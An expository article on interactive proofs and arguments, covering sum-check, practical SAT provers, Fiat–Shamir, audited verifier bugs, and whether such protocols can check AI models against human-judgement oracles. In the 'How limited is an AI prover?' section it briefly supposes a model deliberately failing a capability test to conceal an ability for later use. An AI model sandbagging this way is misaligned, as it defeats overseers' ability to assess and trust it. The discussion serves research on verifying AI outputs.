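A single prover, however powerful, can establish only claims in PSPACE. The number of rounds also matters. In the graph protocol, the verifier can send all 20 renamed graphs at once and get 20 answers back. In sum-check, it has to keep each random number secret until the prover has sent the polynomial for that round. If the dishonest prover in the earlier example had known that r₁ would be 5, it could have sent 44X + 77. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 24, which add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 6, the same as the honest polynomial's. The prover could then have answered honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would have accepted a false sum.

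Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that interactive proofs of coNP claims probably need more rounds as the claims get longer. They proved that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for every coNP claim, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with NP ("there is an x") and coNP ("for every x") and continues with claims that alternate between the two any fixed number of times. If it collapsed, two alternating quantifiers would be enough to express all these claims, which most complexity theorists think is false.

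The two-message proof that two graphs are not isomorphic also suggests that graph isomorphism is probably easier than the hardest problems in NP. If every NP claim could be rewritten as a claim that two graphs are isomorphic, every coNP claim could be rewritten as a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. All coNP claims would then have a two-message proof, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Babai's later algorithm, which decides graph isomorphism in only slightly more than polynomial time, is further evidence for this.

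Unlike a certificate, which can convince anyone who reads it, the record of an interactive proof convinces only a verifier that knows its questions were random. For example, the false proof that begins with 44X + 77 passes every check on paper, and a later reader can't tell whether the verifier chose 5 before or after the prover sent the polynomial.

### Building a prover that finishes in time

In principle, a prover could use sum-check to show that every way of splitting the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves a Pythagorean triple in at least one group. With one variable per number, the protocol would take 7,825 rounds. But a prover that simply computed the sum term by term would have to add 2⁷⁸²⁵ terms, while a SAT solver settled the problem in about two days.

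According to Couillard, Czerner and colleagues in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), provers of this kind are the reason nobody used interactive proofs in automated reasoning. They looked for a prover that could reuse an existing solver's work. Their solver uses binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a flowchart that checks one variable at a time, with identical parts merged. The diagrams correspond exactly to polynomials in which no exponent is above 1 and every 0/1 input gives 0 or 1. When the solver combines two diagrams, its intermediate steps correspond to the polynomials the prover needs for degree reduction. The solver therefore builds everything the prover needs while solving the problem, and the prover only has to evaluate the polynomials at the verifier's random numbers.

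They also replaced the sum at the start with a single value. If no variable in the polynomial has an exponent above 1, setting every variable to ½ gives the average over all 0/1 inputs. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the average is ¾, and multiplying it by 4, the number of possible assignments, gives the sum, 3. This also works modulo an odd prime. Modulo 97, for example, ½ is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.

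Couillard and colleagues tested their program, blic, on 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 competition, with a limit of ten minutes per formula. It solved 96, while three other solvers solved between 87 and 98. The prover's part in the protocol added about 2.8 times as much computation as the diagrams themselves required. The probability of accepting a false answer was at most about one in 800 million.

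They also compared blic with PGBDDQ, a solver that uses similar diagrams but writes an ordinary certificate, on formulas about a domino game. The table shows the results for false formulas of three sizes.

| Size | Time to solve and prove: blic / PGBDDQ | Data for the verifier: blic / PGBDDQ | Verifier's time: blic / PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s / 3.66 s | 1.2 MiB / 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s / 3.83 s |
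| 20 | 0.53 s / 83 s | 11.6 MiB / 199 MiB | 0.06 s / 79 s |
| 40 | 25 s / 4,827 s | 133 MiB / 7,468 MiB | 0.99 s / 5,464 s |

At size 40, the prover and verifier exchanged about 56 times less data than the certificate contained, and the verifier was about 5,500 times faster. Part of the speed difference arises because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and blic in C++. The domino formulas also suit decision diagrams. Couillard and colleagues left out a competition track whose formulas have many variables, because solvers that use decision diagrams do badly on them.

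### Interactive proofs for resolution

Modern SAT solvers don't use decision diagrams, so the same group turned to resolution. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) gives an interactive proof for a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960s method that removes variables one at a time by resolving every possible pair of clauses.

The verifier must be able to follow each step using polynomials alone. The usual arithmetisation doesn't allow this because it mixes the clauses that contain x with those that contain "not x". To keep them apart, the researchers encoded x as 1 − x and "not x" as x³. Multiplication represents "or", addition represents "and", and 0 now stands for true. If the polynomial before a resolution step is ax³ + bx + c, the polynomial after it is −ab + b + c. The procedure runs as follows for the four clauses refuted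 in the last section.

| Step | Clauses | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y" | (1 − x + x³)(1 − y + y³) |
| Resolve on x | "y or y", "y or not y" twice, "not y or not y" | (1 − y + y³)² |
| Tidy the clauses | "y", "not y" | 1 − y + y³ |
| Resolve on y | the empty clause | 1 |

The final polynomial is not 0, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The verifier starts from this last row and works upwards with random numbers, as in the earlier examples. It can evaluate the first row's polynomial directly from the formula, so it never has to read the clauses in between, of which there may be exponentially many.

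The program solved 79 of 108 test formulas within 20 minutes each. The verifier checked all 79 answers about 10,000 times faster than a standard checker could check the ordinary resolution proofs. The prover was slower than the plain procedure by a nearly constant factor. It also needed more memory, because it produces the intermediate formulas in one order and uses them in reverse. But modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, so Czerner and colleagues don't expect the result to affect SAT solving yet.

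Modern solvers produce shorter refutations, but questioning a prover about one doesn't necessarily save the verifier any work. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for convincing a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable while hiding the refutation, which may contain trade secrets. The verifier still helps check every step. An earlier system of this kind certified 220 of 510 refutations and ran out of memory on the others. The new method certifies about 62% more.

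A newer protocol does save the verifier work, and it covers every resolution refutation. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) encodes the entire refutation in three polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two record which pair of earlier clauses each new clause comes from. The verifier uses random numbers to check that every clause follows from its pair and that the last clause is empty. The verifier's running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula, but only with the logarithm of the length of the refutation.

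They tested the protocol on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables, and it finished within an hour on all but 16. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker and received about 1,000 times less data. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver had needed to find the refutation. If the trend continued, the messages for a one-terabyte refutation would total about 50 kilobytes, though the researchers call this extrapolation speculative.

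These figures leave out the protocol's test that the three polynomials are fixed and have no exponent above 1, which the verifier has to know. The full protocol runs this test by questioning a second prover that can't communicate with the first, but the program skips it and trusts the solver. That may be reasonable for someone who has read the solver's code and worries only about bugs, but a malicious prover could invent values after seeing the verifier's questions, and soundness would fail. Czerner and colleagues consider such protocols unsuitable where security matters even with the test included, because the verifier can't check that the two provers are separate.

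The protocol also doesn't cover DRAT, the format of the 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof, because DRAT allows steps that don't follow from earlier clauses.

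## What does a proof cost the prover, and what is given up to make it cheap?

An interactive proof can save the verifier a lot of work, but the prover has to do more than find the answer. In the experiments with SAT solvers, proving an answer took about 3 to 150 times as long as finding it. Those provers could reuse a solver's work. A prover that applies sum-check directly to a formula has a much harder job, because it has to count solutions even to prove that there are none.

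Take the formula "x₀ and not x₀ and (x₁ or x₂)". We can see that it is unsatisfiable without looking at x₁ or x₂, because x₀ can't be both true and false. Its polynomial is x₀(1 − x₀)(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂). In the first round, the honest prover replaces x₀ with X, adds up the values for all choices of x₁ and x₂, and sends 3X(1 − X). The 3 is the number of ways to satisfy "x₁ or x₂". A lazy prover that knows the full sum is 0 might send the zero polynomial, which passes the first check. But if the verifier then picks X = 5, the prover has to show that the remaining sum is 0 when it is −60, so the verifier will almost certainly reject the original claim, even though it is true.

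If we replace "x₁ or x₂" with a formula in 100 variables, the prover has to know exactly how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments satisfy it. Complexity theorists believe that counting solutions is much harder than deciding whether any exist.

### Is the ability to decide enough to prove?

A prover must at least be able to decide the claims it proves. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1992) asks whether this ability is also enough. It is enough for proving that a formula is satisfiable. A prover with a device that only decides satisfiability can set the first variable to true and ask whether the formula is still satisfiable. If the answer is no, it sets that variable to false instead. Repeating this for each variable gives a full satisfying assignment, which takes 100 questions for a formula with 100 variables. The ability to decide is also enough for the hardest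 claims in PSPACE.

For the hardest claims in coNP, such as that a formula is unsatisfiable, every interactive proof that Bellare and Goldwasser knew of required a prover that could do more than decide such claims. The weakest prover known to be sufficient could count solutions. They also showed that some claims in NP are harder to prove interactively than to decide, if a conjecture about much longer running times is true.

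Proving that something doesn't exist can be easier than proving that it does. For example, no square leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 8051, and a prover can show this with the same trick as for non-isomorphic graphs. The verifier secretly picks a random number r and sends the remainder of either r² or 2r², and the prover says which it received. The prover only has to recognise remainders of squares. The obvious way to prove that a number is the remainder of a square is to send a square root. If the modulus is large, finding square roots is about as hard as factoring it, and nobody knows how to factor efficiently using only a device that recognises remainders of squares. Bellare and Goldwasser found a proof that needs only such a device, but it works only when the modulus has a fixed number of prime factors.

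### Using a program to check itself

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the same idea to ordinary software. Their program checker tests a program's answer on one input by running the program on related inputs. The checker accepts if the program is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if the answer being tested is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs.

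A checker can test a program that is meant to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. If the program answers no, the checker runs the earlier protocol for non-isomorphic graphs with the program as the prover, asking each time whether the renamed graph is isomorphic to the first one. If the program answers yes, the checker uses it to build the renaming point by point. It marks a point in each graph, asks whether the marked graphs are still isomorphic, and tries another point in the second graph if they are not. It then checks the finished renaming directly.

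This method doesn't extend to a program that decides whether formulas are satisfiable. If the program answers yes, the checker can use it to find a satisfying assignment, but to check a "no" answer, the checker would need a proof of unsatisfiability from a prover that can only decide satisfiability.

A checker's guarantee covers only the input it checks, whereas formal verification covers every input before the program runs (grant abstract on Grantome). A program that passes a million checks may still be wrong on the next input, but the checker will probably catch that error.

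### When an exhaustive search is affordable

The sum-check prover's work is manageable when the sum has few enough terms. Suppose a prover claims that among 1,024 people there are no four who all know one another. If each person is numbered with ten binary digits, a group of four corresponds to 40 variables. The polynomial is a product of six factors, one for each pair in the group, and each factor is 1 if the pair know each other and 0 if not. The claim is then that the polynomial sums to 0 over all 2⁴⁰ choices of four people.

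The prover adds up a few trillion terms, which takes a modern computer hours at most. The verifier goes through 40 rounds and then evaluates the six factors at random numbers, which takes a few million operations because the table of who knows whom has about a million entries. Each variable has an exponent of at most 3, so with a prime near 2⁶¹ the probability of accepting a false claim is about 120/2⁶¹, or one in 20 million billion.

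Protocols of this kind are doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much faster. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, requires the verifier to run in almost linear time, which is not much longer than it takes to read the input. Doubly efficient proofs are useful only for problems that the verifier could, in principle, solve by itself in polynomial time, and their purpose is to reduce the verifier's computation.

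### The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first published in 2008) gives a doubly efficient protocol for a much wider range of computations. One of its examples is SETI@home, which sent volunteers pieces of radio-telescope data to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report that a piece contained no signals without looking at it. Earlier interactive proofs would not have helped, because their honest provers needed more than polynomial time even for computations that use very little memory.

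The protocol treats a computation as a circuit of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The circuit has S gates arranged in D layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one below. The prover starts with a claim about the output and reduces it to a claim about the layer below, then the next layer, and so on, until it reaches a claim about only the inputs, which the verifier can check itself.

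For example, suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first layer multiplies them in pairs to get 2 and 12, and the output gate adds these to get 14. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

1. The prover claims that the output is 14. It sends the line 2 + 10X, which gives the middle layer's values, 2 at X = 0 and 12 at X = 1. The verifier checks that they add up to 14 and picks a random number, say 5. The line's value there is 52, so the prover now has to show that 52 is correct.
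2. The value at 5 is a weighted sum of the two gates, −4 × 2 + 5 × 12 = 52, so the prover can use sum-check. For gate U, the weight is 9U − 4 and the two inputs are 1 + 2U and 2 + 2U. The prover sends their product, 36U³ + 38U² − 6U − 8. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, −8 and 60, add up to 52. It then picks U = 2, where the polynomial is 420.
3. The verifier works out the weight and the two input expressions at U = 2 and confirms that 14 × 5 × 6 = 420.

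A prover that claims an output of 15 has to send a false line in step 1, such as 3 + 9X. This line agrees with the true one only at X = 1, so at X = 5 the prover has to justify a value of 48 when the true value is 52. It can send another false polynomial in step 2, but it will fail in step 3 unless that polynomial matches the true one at the verifier's random number.

In a larger circuit, the values of a layer form a polynomial V with one variable for each binary digit of a gate's number. If V′ is the polynomial for the layer below, then

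V(z) = Σ [add(z, a, b) × (V′(a) + V′(b)) + mult(z, a, b) × V′(a) × V′(b)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the layer below. For actual gates, add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of a and b, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Sum-check on this formula leaves the prover with claims about V′ at two random points. To combine them, the prover sends the values of V′ along the line through both points, and the verifier picks a random point on that line. Without this step, the number of claims would double at every layer.

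Suppose a circuit has a million inputs and 1,000 layers of about a billion gates each, so its size S is about 10¹². Numbering a billion gates takes 30 bits, so sum-check over pairs of gates takes 60 rounds per layer, or 60,000 in all. The prover sends less than 2 megabytes, and the verifier does a few million operations instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the verifier accepts a false output with probability below one in ten trillion.

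In general, the prover's work is polynomial in S, and the verifier's is about n + D, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove soundness even against provers with unlimited computing power. Later versions cut the prover's work to a small multiple of S, which is a large reduction when S is a trillion.

The verifier doesn't have time to read a trillion gates, so the circuit's wiring must follow a pattern that a program with very little memory can generate. If it doesn't, the verifier can read the wiring once in advance. The protocol also saves the verifier little work when the computation is one long sequence of dependent steps. A billion repeated squarings, for example, need about a billion layers, and the verifier has to work through all of them.

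### Long computations with little memory

In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a doubly efficient proof that can handle long sequences of steps if the program uses little memory. As Goldreich explains, it works for any polynomial-time program whose memory is smaller than the square root of its input's length. With an input of a million symbols, that means fewer than 1,000 symbols of memory.

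Suppose such a program runs for 10¹² steps. The prover can send the contents of the program's memory at 999 evenly spaced moments, which splits the run into 1,000 pieces of a billion steps each. If the claimed output is false, at least one piece must be false, but a verifier that checked one piece at random would usually miss it. Checking every piece separately would take 1,000 proofs.

The prover arranges the proofs of all the pieces as rows of a table and sends a short checksum for each column. The verifier then inspects a few rows and a few columns. If the prover has changed many rows, the verifier will probably pick one of them. If it has changed only a few rows, the checksums determine the whole table, so the prover can't adjust its entries to suit the verifier's questions, and the columns reveal the false piece. This works because the proof system for the pieces allows only one acceptable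 reply at each point. The prover and verifier then apply the same method to the pieces, splitting them further until they are short enough to check. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the input, though it may be very large.

However, requiring unconditional soundness limits which problems can have doubly efficient proofs. Goldreich shows that if a problem has such a proof, a program can solve it using memory not much larger than its input. The program goes through every possible conversation, as in the argument that limits a single prover to PSPACE. So a polynomial-time problem that needs far more memory than this can't have a doubly efficient proof, and many problems within the limit still have no known one.

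### Checking a proof by reading a few symbols

Cryptographers cover the remaining polynomial-time computations, and even all of NP, with arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing time. The first arguments of this kind used probabilistically checkable proofs, long strings in which a verifier can detect an error by reading a few randomly chosen symbols.

The earlier trace for adding the numbers from 1 to 5 had the running totals 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. If a prover changes 15 to 16, only the last step is wrong, so a verifier that checks one of the five steps at random will miss the error 80% of the time. A probabilistically checkable proof spreads the error out. The prover finds a polynomial s of degree at most 5 that passes through the six totals, then writes down its value at every number modulo a prime, say 1,009. Each step should satisfy

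s(X + 1) − s(X) − (X + 1) = 0.

With the correct totals, s(X) is X(X + 1)/2, and the equation holds for every X. With 16 in place of 15, the left side becomes X(X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)/24. This is 0 at the first four steps, 1 at the last, and nonzero at every other number modulo 1,009, so a verifier that tests a random number has a 4/1,009 chance, or about 0.4%, of missing the error.

More complicated programs need additional polynomials. The verifier also has to test that the values in the string come from a polynomial of low degree, since otherwise the prover could choose each value separately. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, states that every claim in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the claim is. Generating and checking an early version of such a proof for a real computation would have taken thousands of years.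 Researchers have since made these proofs much shorter.

The prover must not be able to change the string after learning which symbols the verifier will read. The prover could send the verifier the whole string, but this takes too long if the string has a trillion symbols.

### Kilian's hash tree

In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how a prover can fix a long string by sending only a short one. The prover divides the string into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. The protocol has four messages:

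1. The verifier picks a hash function.
2. The prover sends the root, which is typically 32 bytes long.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the string.
4. The prover sends the blocks at those positions, together with the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

If the string has 2⁴⁰ blocks, each opened block needs 40 neighbouring hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Suppose each test opens three blocks and catches a false proof half the time. With 40 tests, the verifier receives about 154 kilobytes of hashes, and the probability of accepting a false proof is 2⁻⁴⁰.

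A cheating prover would need a collision, two inputs with the same hash, to give a different block at the same position. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than hashes, so the protocol is secure only if the prover can't find one. A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and answer every question however it liked. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best general method for finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

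Nobody has proved that finding collisions is hard. Goldreich shows that if any argument is sound against all efficient provers but not against unlimited ones, some PSPACE problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one. This would separate P from PSPACE, which is a long-standing open problem. Every argument that gives up unconditional soundness therefore depends on a conjecture.

### What happens when the prover asks its own questions

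In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to produce such proofs without interaction between prover and verifier. The prover hashes the claim and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next question in place of a random one from the verifier. Anyone can repeat the hashing to check that the prover used the right questions. In the 1990s Silvio Micali applied this transform to Kilian's protocol and got a short proof in a single message.

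A Fiat–Shamir proof can convince someone who reads it later, unlike the record of an ordinary interactive proof. The dishonest prover in the last section could send 44X + 77 because it knew the verifier would pick 5. With Fiat–Shamir, the number picked depends on the polynomial, so changing one also changes the other.

But the non-interactive version lets the prover retry in secret. In a conversation with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, a cheating prover has about a one in a trillion chance of success, and the verifier sees every failure. In the non-interactive version, the prover can make a small change to its first message, compute the new questions, and try again if they don't suit it. After 2⁴⁰ attempts, it has about a 63% chance of having found an acceptable false proof. At a million attempts per second, this takes one machine 13 days and a thousand machines 18 minutes. With 128 tests instead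 of 40, the hashes in Kilian's protocol would take up about half a megabyte, and a thousand such machines would need about 10²² years for the same chance.

Protocols with many rounds need even more care. If a cheating prover survives each of 40 rounds with probability ½, it gets through a whole conversation with the verifier with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. But if it can ask its own questions and vary its message in every round, it can repeat the first round until it succeeds, then the second, and so on. It then needs about two attempts per round, or 80 in all. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) notes in passing that designers therefore try to make the chance of cheating successfully tiny in each round.

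### Proofs for a run with no fixed end

All these methods assume that the prover knows when the computation ends. In 2008 Paul Valiant introduced incrementally verifiable computation, which lets the prover update a short proof as a program runs. The proof after step t supports the claim that the prover knows an acceptable proof for the state after step t − 1, and that one more step leads from that state to the current one. The verifier checks only the latest proof, which stays about the same length.

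Suppose a prover runs a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. After a trillion steps, the prover can show the program's current state and a short proof that the program reached it without stopping. Another prover can then continue from that state without repeating the earlier steps.

The claim must include the words "I know" because, in an argument, acceptable proofs of false claims usually exist but are too hard to find. The mere existence of an earlier proof therefore wouldn't show that its claim is true. Each proof must be a proof of knowledge, like Schnorr's protocol, so that an extractor can recover the earlier proof. Each extraction multiplies the work, so the theory doesn't cover a chain of a million extractions. Valiant combined the proofs in pairs, like the hashes in Kilian's tree, so a million steps need only 20 levels.

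| Method | What it can prove | Honest prover's work | Which provers it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check with quantifiers | Every claim in PSPACE | Exponential in general | All |
| Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum | Outputs of regular circuits, with the greatest savings when there are few layers | Polynomial in the number of gates | All |
| Reingold–Rothblum–Rothblum | Outputs of polynomial-time programs that use little memory | Polynomial | All |
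| Kilian | Every claim in NP | Polynomial, given a certificate | Those that can't find hash collisions |
| Micali | Every claim in NP, in one message | Polynomial, given a certificate | Those that can make only a limited number of attempts, if the hash function behaves like a random one |
| Valiant | The state of a program at any point in its run | A new proof for each step or batch of steps | Those with limited computing time, if the extraction assumptions hold |

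### A false proof for a real protocol

Cryptographers usually justify the Fiat–Shamir transform by assuming that the hash function is completely random. No real hash function is, since anyone can write down the short program that computes it. Since around 2000, researchers have built protocols that are secure with a random function but fail with every real one. These protocols were so artificial that most practitioners ignored them.

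Khovratovich and colleagues found the same failure in a protocol that people use. The protocol combines the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a long secret input as Kilian's root fixes a string. They showed that for any hash function, someone who can choose the program can construct one for which the verifier accepts a false claim. The program contains a copy of the hash function, so it can compute the verifier's question in advance and make the false claim pass on that question. Incrementally verifiable computation needs programs that contain the hash function, because each proof is about a program that checks the previous proof, and that check includes hashing.

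They also showed that an attacker can rewrite almost any program so that it still gives the same output on every input, yet the verifier accepts a false output for an input the attacker chooses. A verifier therefore has to know how a program is written as well as what function it computes, and a hidden flaw like this could be very hard to find in a long program.

The attack doesn't affect the interactive version of the protocol, which remains sound if the commitment is secure. It doesn't exploit a weakness in any particular hash function, so replacing the function with a better one wouldn't help. It needs a program with enough layers to compute the hash function and the commitment, and it doesn't seem to work on the simple, standard programs that people sometimes use the protocol for. Khovratovich and his co-authors don't know of a similar attack on protocols in which the prover first commits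 to its whole execution trace, but they warn that one may exist.

Khovratovich and colleagues reported their attack to Polyhedra, whose Expander software uses a version of the protocol, and the company introduced countermeasures. One approach is to use a hash function that needs more layers than the program is allowed to have. It is not yet known whether such measures make the protocol secure. Other researchers have proved the transform secure for certain protocols under standard cryptographic assumptions, mostly for programs without secret inputs. Khovratovich and colleagues see their attack as a reason to make those versions practical.

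### Bugs in the verifier

A program can accept false proofs even if the protocol it implements is sound. A common mistake is to leave something out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. If a programmer leaves out the claim itself, a prover can sometimes choose its answers first and then work out which claim they seem to prove. In 2012 David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi reported this mistake in Helios, an online voting system.

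Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, describe a subtler case, which they found in September 2023 while auditing a verifier for Linea, a system that processes Ethereum transactions in batches and proves that it did so correctly. To save time, the verifier combined two checks into one using a random number u. If the first check is off by e₁ and the second by e₂, the verifier accepts when e₁ + u × e₂ = 0. When the prover has to fix both errors before it learns u, the errors almost never cancel. But this verifier computed u from a hash that left out two of the prover's final messages. The prover could therefore work out u first and then solve two equations to find messages that would pass. If u is 5, errors of −10 and 2 cancel.

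The auditors demonstrated the attack with a forged proof, and it succeeded essentially every time. In a live system, a malicious prover could have used it to claim other people's assets. The bug was in gnark, an open-source library, whose maintainers confirmed it and published a critical security advisory in October 2023. They fixed the bug by including the missing messages in the hash.

Linea's auditors found this bug before release, but a bug in the live cryptocurrency Zcash went unnoticed for over a year. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that develops Zcash, discovered that its public parameters contained extra values that a prover could use to forge proofs and create unlimited money. The flaw came from a published paper that experts had read. The company fixed the flaw in October 2018 and announced it the following February. It found no sign that anyone had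 exploited the bug, but Zcash's proofs hide transaction amounts, so nobody could confirm this from the transaction records.

These mistakes don't depend on the prover's computing power. A theorem that a protocol is sound against every prover doesn't help a verifier that accidentally runs a different protocol.

### How limited is an AI prover?

An argument is secure only if the prover can't break its cryptography, so anyone who uses one with an AI model has to judge whether the model could. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) follows earlier work in assuming that AI models, though powerful, have limited computing time. That assumption is correct, but the security of an argument depends on two different limits.

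We can estimate from a prover's hardware how many operations it can perform. The Bitcoin network computes roughly 10²¹ hashes per second. At that rate, the roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts needed to find a collision in a good 256-bit hash function by trying inputs at random would take about 11 billion years, so no AI model will find one this way.

The prover is also limited by the methods it knows, which we can't infer from its hardware. The figure of 2¹²⁸ assumes that the prover doesn't know a much faster way to find collisions. Cryptographers trust a hash function because many people have tried and failed to break it. This is good evidence about what human researchers can do, but weaker evidence about an AI system that may be better at mathematics than they are. Proof systems also differ in what they assume. Kilian's protocol needs only a hash function, while the commitments in the Linea verifier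 also rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, the problem behind Schnorr's protocol. A large enough quantum computer could solve that problem quickly.

A verifier could test the prover by asking it to find a collision, but failure wouldn't show that it can't, because a model that had learned how could fail deliberately in order to use the ability later.

An interactive argument gives a cheating prover less time to prepare than a non-interactive one. In Kilian's protocol, the verifier can choose a new hash function at the start and demand a reply within a minute, so a prover who wants to cheat has only that minute to find a collision. In a non-interactive proof, the prover knows the hash function in advance and can work on it for years. But the time limit doesn't help if the prover already has a method for finding collisions in every function the verifier might choose.

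The verifier can avoid the assumption by using a protocol that is sound against every prover, if one exists for the computation and the verifier has the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues give both an unconditionally sound protocol and an argument for computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge or a database, and whose results don't depend on a few wrong answers. Suppose the circuit has 1,000 layers and consults the source in ten successive stages. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the unconditionally sound protocol takes about 10,000 rounds, while the argument takes a small fixed number.

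## What happens when the computation depends on human judgement?

The protocols described so far work only if the verifier has a full description of the computation, such as a formula, a circuit or a program. Many tasks people give to AI models include steps that nobody can describe this way. Suppose a company has an AI model draft a contract with 10,000 clauses and wants to know whether every clause is acceptable. The answer depends on a lawyer's judgement, which nobody has a program to compute.

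Complexity theorists can still treat a lawyer's review of a contract as a computation by letting a program query an oracle, a source of answers with no known internal description. The program sends clause 1 to the lawyer, who acts as the oracle, gets back "acceptable" or "not acceptable", continues with clause 2, and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The verifier can inspect the rule but not how the lawyer reaches each answer. The oracle could also be a large database, such as the web. Chen and colleagues also use contracts as their example. Developers who train a model to write contracts need a verdict on each draft, and paying a person to read every draft in full would cost too much.

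In this model, the lawyer's answers are correct by definition. If the lawyer would accept a clause that ruins the company, a proof that the contract passes review is still sound. The verifier only has to establish what result the review would give if the lawyer answered every question, and it has to do so by asking the lawyer a few of them.

### Where sum-check breaks

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random numbers, but an oracle is not defined at those points. Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let O(x₁, x₂) be 1 if a lawyer would object to clause x₁x₂, and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that the lawyer would object to none of the clauses, so the four values sum to 0. The lawyer would in fact object only to clause 10, so the true sum is 1.

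The prover sends the zero polynomial in both rounds, which passes the verifier's checks. If the verifier's random numbers are 5 and 7, it still has to confirm that O(5, 7) = 0. To do that, it would have to ask the lawyer about clause (5, 7), which doesn't exist.

The verifier could define O(5, 7) using the only polynomial that matches the lawyer's four answers and has no exponent above 1. Its value at that point is

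24 × O(0, 0) − 28 × O(0, 1) − 30 × O(1, 0) + 35 × O(1, 1).

This comes to −30, so the prover's claim is false. But the verifier needs all four answers to calculate this, and with 10,000 clauses it would need 10,000 answers. It also can't ask the lawyer to make up a value for O(5, 7), because it would almost certainly not fit the polynomial. When the claim is about a formula, the verifier avoids this problem by computing the value from the formula's text.

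### Results that hold for every oracle

A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that it fails, with probability 1, for a random oracle, whose answers are in effect coin tosses. Some claims that a program can decide with polynomial memory and access to this oracle then have no interactive proof with a single prover.

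An example is the claim that the oracle answers yes to an even number of the 2ⁿ possible questions of length n. A program can check this by asking the questions in order, storing only its place and whether the count so far is even. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny fraction of the questions, and changing the answer to any one question it did not ask would make a true claim false.

Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has used this result to propose a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. We can ask people questions, but we can't write a person down as a circuit or evaluate one at numbers such as 5 and 7.

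The team calls its rule a heuristic and has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which the team says could be good news because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies only when something like a person does the checking, so it doesn't rule out other methods when a program can verify the answer. A result that relativises may still not be useful. Giving both sides the same oracle captures the limits of human intuition, but capturing the limits of the machine's intuition requires a second oracle.

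The heuristic may also rule out protocols that would work with human judgement. A random oracle's answers have no pattern, but a lawyer who objects to one penalty clause will probably object to a similar one. A protocol could exploit such regularities if somebody could state them precisely. Much of the research has instead turned to debate, which uses two competing provers and does relativise.

### If every answer matters, the verifier must check every answer

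Switching from proofs to arguments doesn't solve the problem. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows this for cryptographic hash functions rather than people. In the random oracle model (ROM), which treats a hash function as a random function that programs can query, there are no succinct arguments for computations that make such queries. These arguments would have helped to build proofs for runs with no fixed end.

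They proved that for any time limit t, some computation that takes about t steps has a result that no verifier can check with far fewer than t oracle queries. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and only has to be sound against provers with limited computing time. They also proved that for claims with certificates of length t, the prover has to send messages whose total length is roughly proportional to t, even if the verifier may make many more than t queries.

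The first proof uses computations that depend on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Suppose a lawyer would answer 1,000 questions, and an honest prover can convince the verifier that the number of yeses is even while the verifier asks the lawyer only 100 of the questions. If a second lawyer gives the opposite answer to one randomly chosen question and otherwise agrees with the first, the number of yeses becomes odd and the claim is false.

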